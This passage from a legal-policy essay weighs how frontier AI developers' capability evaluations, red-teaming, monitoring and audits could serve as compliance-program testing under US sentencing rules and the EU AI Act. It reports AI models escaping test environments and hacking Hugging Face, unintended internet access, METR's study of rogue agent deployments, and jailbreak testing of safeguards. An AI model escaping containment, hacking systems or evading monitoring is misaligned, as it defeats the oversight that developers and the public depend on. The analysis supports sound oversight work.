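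It is also unclear who will perform the Illinois audits. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argue that the statute describes a profession that doesn't exist. California's lawmakers had the same worry when they drafted a start date of 2030. The first Illinois audits could do little more than check that the right documents exist, which would carry little weight with a prosecutor.

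### Europe requires the tests themselves

Article 55 of the EU AI Act more directly requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using standardized, state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing (red-teaming). According to Kodama and Chen, this applies to models deployed in the EU that reach 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold, unless the EU's AI Office grants a waiver.

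A company can demonstrate compliance by following the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, whose Safety and Security chapter covers these models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed that chapter. Meta declined, so it must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means. In its guidelines, the European Commission suggests that such a company compare its own measures with the Code's, and warns that the company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

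Signatories to the Code must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code also sets conditions for the tests, which is rare in this area of law. Where the assessment requires it, evaluators should have versions of the model with minimal safeguards, the model's written reasoning, earlier test results, and enough computing power and staff. The Code recommends at least twenty business days of access before release. Kodama and Chen explain that the developer's own team should have these resources, and that outside evaluators should get adequate access, information and time.

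Outside evaluation is the default for signatories. Under Appendix 3.5, they must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model in addition to their own staff. There are two exceptions:

- The new model is "similarly safe or safer", which means roughly that it poses no more risk than an earlier model whose safety the developer has already established.
- The developer looked for a qualified evaluator early enough and could not appoint one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

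A developer that relies on either exception must justify doing so in its model report to the AI Office. The first exception could cover many releases, because companies often make modest updates to existing models. It also depends on the developer's own comparison, so if the developer's tests understate what the new model can do, the model may wrongly appear to need no outside evaluation.

An EU evaluator examines the model and may learn nothing about whether the company keeps its promises. Illinois auditors review the company instead, and may do so without examining the model at all. A prosecutor assessing a compliance program would want some of both, but the Illinois review is closer to what the ECCP describes.

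It is unclear whether European law counts as an "applicable" regulation when a US court sentences a company. An American prosecutor might do better to cite the Code as evidence of industry practice, because four leading US developers have signed it.

### Whether the EU Act reaches testing before release

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*). It may soon use these powers. Bloomberg reported on December 4, according to Reuters, that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, following the escapes from their test environments.

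The Act may give the companies a defense. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model, which Kodama and Chen quote, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, and some lawyers were arguing that the research exemption puts such testing outside the Act (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026).

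There are decent arguments that the Act can apply before a model's release. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". A model that breaks into another company's servers is operating in the real world, although its developer could reply that it meant to run a sealed laboratory test. The Commission's guidelines also contemplate access to evaluate models throughout their "entire model lifecycle", and the twenty days the Code recommends for evaluators fall before release. The case for the exemption is weaker still if the company was testing a model it already sold.

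A possible compromise reading is that the provider would have to give the Commission proof of adequate testing once a model went on sale, but the Commission could not punish it for accidents during the tests. That would suit developers quite well, because the most dangerous part of their testing would fall outside the Act. The Act's wording doesn't settle which reading is correct, and a formal investigation would probably force the Commission to take a position.

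### The FRONTIER Act would make audits national

The federal bill is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

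Large developers would have to publish a framework that meets federal minimum requirements and undergo an annual independent compliance audit, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). Both duties would start within a year of enactment, or 90 days after a company qualified. Developers would have to publish a high-level summary and a redacted version of each audit report within 30 days, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes legislation. They would also have to disclose third-party involvement when they release a model, as in California.

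Unlike the Illinois law, the bill would have the government license independent verification organizations to judge whether each "very large" developer's framework, if properly followed, is adequate for reducing catastrophic risk, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill. A separate auditor would certify that the company had followed its framework. The adequacy review would keep a developer from passing an audit by promising little. Prosecutors would also have separate documents on the framework's design and on how the company applied it.

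The bill would override state rules on transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the laws it would displace. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, objects that the bill does not protect whistleblowers. That is a weakness for an audit system, because an employee who knows that a company rigged a test may be the only person able to tell the auditor.

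### What the companies pledged at the White House

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up "four layers of controls and audits". In the first, the company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they don't hack other systems. In the second, an internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. In the fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved.

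The third layer is external assessment. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes a pledge by each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether the "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".

This is in substance control testing, and a bank compliance officer would recognize the arrangement. It fits the ECCP better than most capability evaluations do, because the outsider looks at whether safeguards work and the results go to the board. But the wording about the outsider is loose. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces the accord's text almost in full. In that text, the signatories set no schedule for the assessments, do not define "independent", and do not promise to publish anything,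 so a single review by a friendly consultant might satisfy it.

The accord also sets no penalty for ignoring it. Trump called it "morally binding", and it creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. But the signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and they agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

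A prosecutor could still offer the accord in court as evidence of what the industry considers good practice. The argument would be strongest against a company that signed the accord and then hired no outside evaluator. The company could answer that the signatories have only promised to use outside evaluators, so doing so isn't yet industry practice. That answer will get weaker if the other signatories do what they pledged.

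## What capability tests examine and how often they are run

Legislators have left most testing methods to the developers, so a test's value to a prosecutor depends on what the developer examined and when. Most dangerous-capability evaluations examine the model. Different checks are needed to learn whether a safeguard works or whether staff followed the company's safety framework. Any of these results can go out of date within months, because developers keep releasing stronger models and changing their safeguards.

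### One biology evaluation, step by step

A developer usually publishes its test results in a system card, a document released with a new model that describes the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 includes an exercise on biological threats. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

The threat is that someone might use a model to develop a new kind of biological or chemical weapon. Very few people have the skills for this, and Anthropic describes their expertise as the limiting factor in the card for the previous version, Mythos 5.1. A model that could replace that expertise would therefore make such weapons much easier to develop.

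A model reaches CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for this threat, if it can functionally replace those experts. A lower threshold, CB-1, covers models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The exercise helped Anthropic decide whether Mythos 5.2 had gone further.

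Testers can't ask volunteers to design a real weapon, so they use substitute tasks that require similar skills. An exercise with Mythos 5.2 had two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths (a group of metals). Sixteen people took part in each scenario. They had 16 hours to work on the task with the model, and graders then scored their reports.

Two features of the setup helped with elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability. Mythos has looser biology safeguards than Fable, the version for general users, so it is less likely to refuse a relevant question. People who work with a model for hours can also correct its mistakes and pursue its better ideas, which a fixed list of questions doesn't allow. But the teams reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed partly to the software and tools around the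 model. The teams might have scored higher with better tools.

In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days. Their estimate for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released in September, was 8.4 days. But no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

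Anthropic inferred that Mythos 5.2 is very good at reviewing literature and running computational analyses, but poor at judging which ideas are new and which technical details matter. A model with those faults can speed up an expert's work without replacing the expert. A team of bacteriophage experts got the best overall score, which fits this view. But the inference depends on the substitute tasks being about as hard as developing a real weapon. Graders and participants also only estimated the time savings, which is weaker evidence than RAND's comparison of teams with and without a model.

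Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Organizations doing biomedical or security research can apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

Mowshowitz agrees with the decision on CB-2, but complains that Anthropic did not explain what score would have triggered the threshold, and doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability ahead of time. The missing score is a problem for a company that wants legal credit, because prosecutors can't easily check whether the company followed its own rule if the rule doesn't specify what result would have changed the decision.

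A developer can also reach such a decision largely by comparing the model with an earlier one. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reasons that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. This reasoning is sensible if the earlier judgment was right, but if Anthropic had underestimated Mythos 5.1, it would probably have repeated the mistake with Opus 5.5.

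### The model, the safeguard and the company

Fable and Mythos also show why it matters what a test examines. They are the same model, so a test of what it can do with viruses gives the same result for both. To find out whether a stranger can get dangerous help from Fable, testers have to attack its safeguards. Anthropic's staff are responsible for ensuring that only suitable organizations get Mythos, and no experiment on the model would reveal if an employee approved a customer without the required checks.

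The table matches the main practices with the legal requirements they could serve.

| Practice | What it examines | Legal element it could serve | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | The model's ability | Periodic risk assessment, section 8B2.1(c) | Whether any safeguard works |
| Red-teaming of a safeguard | The safeguard | Control testing under the ECCP; evaluating the program, (b)(5)(B) | Whether staff follow the rules |
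| Monitoring of models in use | What users, staff and AI agents do | Monitoring to detect crime, (b)(5)(A), where it covers the company's own people | Whatever happens outside the monitored systems |
| Audit against the safety framework | The organization's conduct | Auditing and evaluating the program, (b)(5) | Whether the framework is strict enough |

### Why a capability score is mostly risk assessment

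The case against treating capability evaluations as program testing runs as follows:

1. A test of a compliance program has to show whether the company's policies, controls, people and checks work.
2. A capability evaluation shows what a model can do.
3. What a model can do does not reveal whether the company's policies, controls, people and checks work.
4. So a capability evaluation is not a test of the program. It informs the company about a danger it has to manage, which is the purpose of a risk assessment.

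The first premise is hard to dispute, since it follows from the Sentencing Guidelines and from the questions prosecutors ask. The second is nearly true by definition, although a poorly run evaluation may show less than the model can do.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which seems right. A developer with a weak model and no safeguards would get a more reassuring score than a developer that guards a very dangerous model well. Similarly, a bank that measures how much cash passes through each branch learns where money laundering is most likely, but not whether its tellers report suspicious deposits.

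Capability evaluations still matter, because a company that has never measured what its model can do would struggle to explain how it chose its safeguards. But most of them examine what a customer or an unsupervised model might do, so they are imperfect even as the risk assessment that the Guidelines require.

Developers have two good objections. One is that a safety framework makes the score part of a control, because a high score obliges the company to act. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because its abilities had increased so much, and instead gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting a release in nine of the twelve policies it compared.

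This makes the evaluation part of the compliance program, but operating a control is different from testing it. A bank is operating its program when it rates a new customer as high-risk and looks more closely at the account. To test the rating system, it might check whether customers later convicted of money laundering had received high ratings. A developer could similarly run its evaluation on a model it already knows to be dangerous and check whether the result leads staff to apply stronger safeguards.

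Such a test needs a fairly precise trigger. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. By contrast, the version of Anthropic's framework adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis than before on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card. This may well produce better judgments, since one score can mislead, but it gives anyone checking the company's decisions less to check them against.

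The other objection is that prosecutors treat tests of technology as relevant, since the ECCP has them ask whether a company tests its AI to see that it works as intended. This objection is strong wherever the developer intends a particular result. For example, the Opus 5.5 system card reports that Anthropic ran the model as an agent without the additional safeguards it uses in production, and found that it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models evaluated. Anthropic wants its models to refuse such requests, so this was a test of whether the technology worked as intended.

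Most capability evaluations have no intended result in this sense, so the objection does not cover them. That changes if the developer tells customers or officials that its model is below a dangerous threshold, because the evaluation then also checks whether the company is telling the truth, which would matter a good deal in a fraud case.

### Red-teaming is closer to control testing

To test a control, a company needs to know what the control should do and be able to check whether it does. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 meet both conditions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes them as diverting queries on certain topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Red-teamers could write requests that the safeguards should divert, disguise them in various ways, and count how many still reach Fable 5. The developer would then repair the safeguards and have the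 testers try again.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. Users can tell from this roughly how often the safeguards will interrupt them. Prosecutors would be more interested in how many dangerous requests got through, which the 5% figure doesn't show.

Anthropic reported finding no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in Opus 5.5's cyber safeguards. A jailbreak is a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. This finding is much closer to what a compliance officer would want to know, but its value depends on the testers' skill and how long they tried. A prosecutor would also ask about less severe jailbreaks and how quickly the company dealt with them.

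Most red-teaming of this kind tests whether customers can misuse a model. If an employee committed the crime, the relevant safeguards would be those that restrain employees and the AI agents they run, such as access limits, sealed test environments and internal monitoring. Developers can have these tested too. In 2026, outside testers found gaps in one developer's internal monitoring, and the developer then extended its coverage. A company that can document such a finding and repair has good answers to the ECCP's questions about control testing.

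### Only an audit can show whether the company kept its promises

Suppose a safety framework requires a biology evaluation of the final version of every model before release, and the system card for a new model reports a low score. A reader of the card can't tell whether staff tested the final version or an earlier one, whether they ran the evaluation three times and reported the lowest result, or whether an executive approved the release before any result came in. Testing the model again wouldn't reveal any of this, because the evidence would be in test logs, dated approvals, emails and the memories of the people involved.

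An auditor could examine that evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors verify developers' safety and security claims and judge their practices against their own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practices. The auditors would have access to governance records and could interview staff. The paper warns against drawing conclusions about a whole company from a test of one component, and holds that even rigorous tests of models are not enough to check every safety claim. Several contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI models and might benefit from more demand for audits, but they are right that a test of a model can't establish what its developer's staff did.

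Changes to a framework need the same scrutiny. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes updates to two of the company's thresholds, one for developing novel biological and chemical weapons and one for automating AI research. A developer can have good reasons to change a threshold, since early ones were often vague, but it could also move one after a bad score to avoid crossing it. An auditor could check for this by comparing the date of each change with the dates of the company's test results.

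A company's internal auditors could do this work as well, if management left them free to do it. Prosecutors can get the records by subpoena, but by then the company is already under investigation and has lost the chance to find the problem on its own.

### Before release, on a schedule, or all the time

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that nine of the twelve companies' policies cover when or how often to evaluate models. Companies typically plan to do so during training and before and after release. The evaluation before release has the most obvious practical use, because the company can still hold the model back, but by itself it is only a snapshot in the ECCP's sense.

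Test results can go out of date quickly, as Fable 5 shows. Anthropic launched it on June 9, 2026 with deliberately cautious safeguards. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August 7 the company had cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still blocking dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The change may have been sensible, since overly strict safeguards can stop ordinary biologists from working. But a red-teaming result from June would no longer show how well the biology safeguards worked in August. A good compliance program would include a new test after such a change and a record of who approved it.

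Testing at fixed intervals is one way to keep results current. Outsiders can easily check whether a company kept to the schedule, and the company can't postpone a test because it is busy with a launch. However, a test does little good if the company replaces its safeguards soon afterward.

Tests can also be run after certain events, such as a new model, a serious incident or a change to a safeguard. They are most likely to find something then, but someone has to decide whether such an event has occurred. Anthropic combines this approach with a regular schedule, according to *Section 2*. It publishes regular risk reports on all its models and a system card for each new one. If a new model is "significantly more capable", the company must also discuss how this affects the previous risk report. The word "significantly" leaves Anthropic some room to decide that no discussion is necessary.

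Frequent releases can make event-based testing look more regular than it is. Anthropic presented new versions of its most capable models in April, June, September and November 2026, which gave it several occasions for testing, but those dates followed its product plans. If it stopped releasing models for a year, its staff would presumably keep using new models and adjusting the safeguards on old ones, but no release would prompt a new evaluation.

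Continuous checks would fill some of these gaps. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. Under that rule, the conclusion of a June test of Fable 5's biology safeguards would have expired as soon as Anthropic loosened them. They also recommend matching the type of review to the speed of change, with periodic in-depth reviews for governance and safety culture, extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and automated monitoring for software settings and the behavior of deployed models.

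This standard is more demanding than the one in the Sentencing Guidelines, since "periodically" does not mean continuously. But meeting it would help a company defend its schedule as reasonable. A prosecutor is likely to accept a yearly review of reporting lines, but a yearly test of a filter that engineers change every month would be harder to justify.

### Models that the company uses before release

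Evaluating a model just before release is too late if employees have already been using it for months. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm even if the company never offers it to outsiders. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation.

The legal framework also fits internal use better than misuse by customers. If an employee uses an unreleased model to break into a competitor's servers, partly to help the employer, the company could be liable under the usual rules of corporate liability. Tests of who can use such a model, what systems it can access and who monitors it are therefore close to the core of a compliance program.

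Anthropic's *Risk Report* covers unreleased models. It describes a review process for models before internal deployment and details how the company monitors their use. On July 15, 2026, the report's coverage date, the company's most capable model overall was an unreleased one it called Model 2. Risk assessments tied strictly to releases would have left this model out.

Outsiders have also reviewed how companies use AI internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, the reasoning those models write out as they work, and non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission.

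METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not make it highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. It expected the risk to grow substantially within months, so its conclusion applied only for a short time. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

METR designed the exercise to assess whole companies and to be repeated periodically, independently of release dates. In those respects it resembles the periodic review of a compliance program much more than a system card does. Its subject was still narrower than that of a compliance review, because METR examined what AI agents might do, not whether employees were breaking the law.

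Some thresholds depend entirely on internal use. Anthropic tracks whether AI has doubled the pace of its own AI development, and in September 2026 the Opus 5.5 card reported no sustained doubling. According to Mowshowitz, METR later estimated that AI was speeding up this work by a factor of about 1.9, just under the threshold, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have treated the threshold as crossed. A company can cross such a threshold between releases if its staff find better ways to use the models they already have.

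### How quickly a test result goes out of date

METR's research on the pace of AI progress gives a rough idea of how often developers need to test. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains METR's main measure, the time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then estimates the task length at which a model would succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour time horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, regardless of how long the model takes.

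In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 20, 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow about tenfold in a year.

| Months since the last test | Number of doublings | Growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 1.2-fold |
| 3 | 0.83 | 1.8-fold |
| 6 | 1.67 | 3.2-fold |
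| 12 | 3.33 | About tenfold |

Public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. If the trend continued, they would grow to about 86 hours after six months and about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, after a year. A developer that tested only once a year could be relying on results from models with a tenth of the time horizon of its current ones. California's default of a summary every three months for internal use looks reasonable by comparison, since time horizons would not quite double in that time.

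The doubling time seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. Even if it were off by 10% in either direction, time horizons would still grow roughly 8-fold to 13-fold in a year. The time horizons of individual models are less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

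It is much less clear what a longer time horizon means for dangerous abilities. METR's tasks include cybersecurity, so its trend is probably a better guide to hacking than to biological weapons, which also require laboratory work. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the time horizons themselves differ greatly in length. Whether a model that fails half the time is useful for a crime may also depend on whether the criminal can try again.

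METR's figures also come from tasks with clear answers. The November update added some tasks that depend on judgment, and the models did much worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the model-designed evaluations useful. Similarly, in Anthropic's biology exercise, the graders' estimate of the time saved nearly doubled between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, but the best feasibility score was still no higher than 3 out of 10. Looking only at the time saved would have made CB-2 seem much closer than it probably was.

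Equal proportional increases in the time horizon do not represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that the step from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for the systems than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Some critics think the trend exaggerates what models can do in practice. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates derived from METR's measurements with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some gap is expected because real work is messier than a benchmark. The comparison is a good reason not to take "270 hours" literally, but a criminal with a narrow, well-defined goal may face fewer of the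 complications that slow models down in an office.

For these reasons, a developer shouldn't derive its testing schedule from the formula alone. A small improvement may carry a model over a threshold, while a tenfold increase in the time horizon may leave it below. Still, the trend makes yearly capability evaluations hard to defend for a company that keeps developing stronger models. More frequent testing is also practical. METR usually needs at least one or two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, so a developer with far more staff and computing power could repeat its most important evaluations every few months.

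## When developers grade their own tests

Frequent testing does little good if a company misreads the results. In most dangerous-capability evaluations, the developer chooses the test, runs it, scores it and decides what the score means. Each step requires judgment from people who work for a company that wants to release the model, so the company can reach a reassuring answer without anyone lying.

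### What a developer decides

A developer starts by choosing which threats to test for. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic focused on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". No company can test for everything, but a developer can't get a bad score on a threat it leaves out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, Mowshowitz finds it odd that Anthropic still leaves hacking out of its core threats. He understands the argument that hacking alone isn't catastrophic enough, but thinks a developer has to deal with it in practice.

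The wording of a threshold matters too. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's newer threshold for novel biological weapons covers only models that can substitute for scarce human experts. That may well be the most likely danger, but a model that helped in some other way could stay below the threshold.

The tasks can also be too hard or too easy. If they are harder than the danger they stand for, a capable model fails them and seems safe. If they are too easy, the test becomes saturated, meaning that every new model passes and testers can no longer tell a somewhat dangerous model from a very dangerous one. Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research are saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). A company whose tests are saturated has to rely on softer evidence, such as the opinions of its staff.

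How hard the testers try also affects the score. Staff who expect a low score may accept one without checking it, but inspect the software and repeat the test if the score is alarmingly high. Each check is reasonable, but mistakes that make the model look weak will go uncorrected more often than mistakes that make it look strong.

Developers who run their own tests also have to read the results. In a letter about the Hugging Face attack, state attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI that it may have broken state and federal law. They quoted a claim by four people familiar with the company's training practices that it often ran several evaluations at once, which produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up.

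Scoring rules can decide a close case. Suppose a model reaches a threshold if it completes at least half the tasks in a test. Out of 20 tasks, it completes nine and fails nine, and the software crashes on the other two. Counting the crashes as failures gives 45%, while leaving them out gives 50%. Either rule is defensible, but a developer that picks one after seeing the numbers is also choosing whether the model reaches the threshold.

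Even an agreed score needs interpretation, as when Anthropic gave the low feasibility scores in its biology exercise more weight than the time saved.

Developers also choose what to publish. They have good reasons to hold back some details, since a full account of a biology test could help someone build a weapon. But a skeptical reader may need those details to check the conclusion.

Finally, a developer can amend its framework even after seeing a bad score. The changelog in Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), lists five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Some of the changes may only have fixed unclear wording. But Mowshowitz expects that if a leading developer's model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the developer would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. Mowshowitz also expects developers to act on an obvious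 danger even when the model is technically below the threshold.

Small effects compound, so if four of these choices each lowered a score by a tenth, a model that should have scored 60% would score about 39%.

### Why internal tests still deserve weight

A prosecutor can't dismiss a test just because the developer ran it. The Sentencing Guidelines don't specify who must evaluate a compliance program, and the ECCP treats internal audit as a normal part of one. Even banks, which the law requires to have their anti-money-laundering controls independently tested, may use their own staff, as long as those people don't run the controls.

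Insiders also have the best access to a model and know the most about it. They can test a model while it is still in training, remove its safeguards, and ask the engineer who built a tool why it failed. Outsiders rarely have this much access. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR's 2026 study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research relied on internal data and conversations with staff, and that METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself.

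Developers can find some problems that outside testers can't. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that over eleven months it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors without its bioweapon filters. It also downgraded its own February safety verdict, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An outsider testing the public product would probably never have found this gap. Prosecutors hope to see companies report their own failures and lower their own grades, as Anthropic did here.

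The same episode shows that insiders can miss a problem for a long time. Mowshowitz notes a similar case at Anthropic, where models in an evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times and the company discovered this only in a retrospective review after the events at OpenAI. Even people with good access need the time and authority to look for such problems.

### A survey of sixteen employees

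METR has twice checked Anthropic's conclusions about automated research. A model that can do research without people could speed up dangerous work, including the development of stronger AI. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Five employees initially chose an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

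In May 2026 METR published its finding that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes several problems with the survey:

- The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who saw a 45% chance would have ticked the same box as one who thought it impossible.
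- The survey's title and opening line told employees that Anthropic would use it to rule a higher risk level in or out. A table heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".
- Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think it had pressed them hard, but saw only summaries of the conversations.
- One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted this as a no. The accurate result was fifteen noes and one missing answer.

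METR also objected to the threat Anthropic had chosen. Anthropic had argued that the model could not fully automate research, but AI could speed up research dramatically without full automation. For example, models could do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyze the results while people still chose the direction.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on months of Opus 4.6 use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed. Prosecutors evaluate the process as well as the result, so they would give a developer less credit for a correct conclusion based on a weak survey than for the same conclusion based on a sound one.

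Anthropic answered METR's questions, shared non-public evidence, and did not use its power to veto the review. METR expected Anthropic to make two corrections, disclosing the missing answer and adding the word "modest" to its description of the tool improvements. METR therefore published a second version of its review that dropped those two criticisms but kept its more serious objections to the survey.

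### A speed-up of almost two

By August 2026, Anthropic's early-warning threshold was a doubling of the pace of its AI development. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company measures this against the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly be due to AI.

Anthropic wrote public and private versions of its August report. In the public version, it reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR read the private version and calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two"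 would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

The public statement was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two, but nobody can measure this kind of speed-up so precisely. For October, METR itself estimated a factor of about two on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. With a range that wide, the outcome depends on who gets the benefit of the doubt, and in August Anthropic gave it to itself.

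Outsiders can't easily check METR's judgment either. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but it was hard to say exactly how much, and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

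The same week, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already met it. Later in November, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. Häggström (2026) considers this hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

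Prosecutors could subpoena both versions of the August report and judge whether the public wording was a fair summary. The private estimate could also help them prove what the company knew.

### Disputes over whether a company followed its framework

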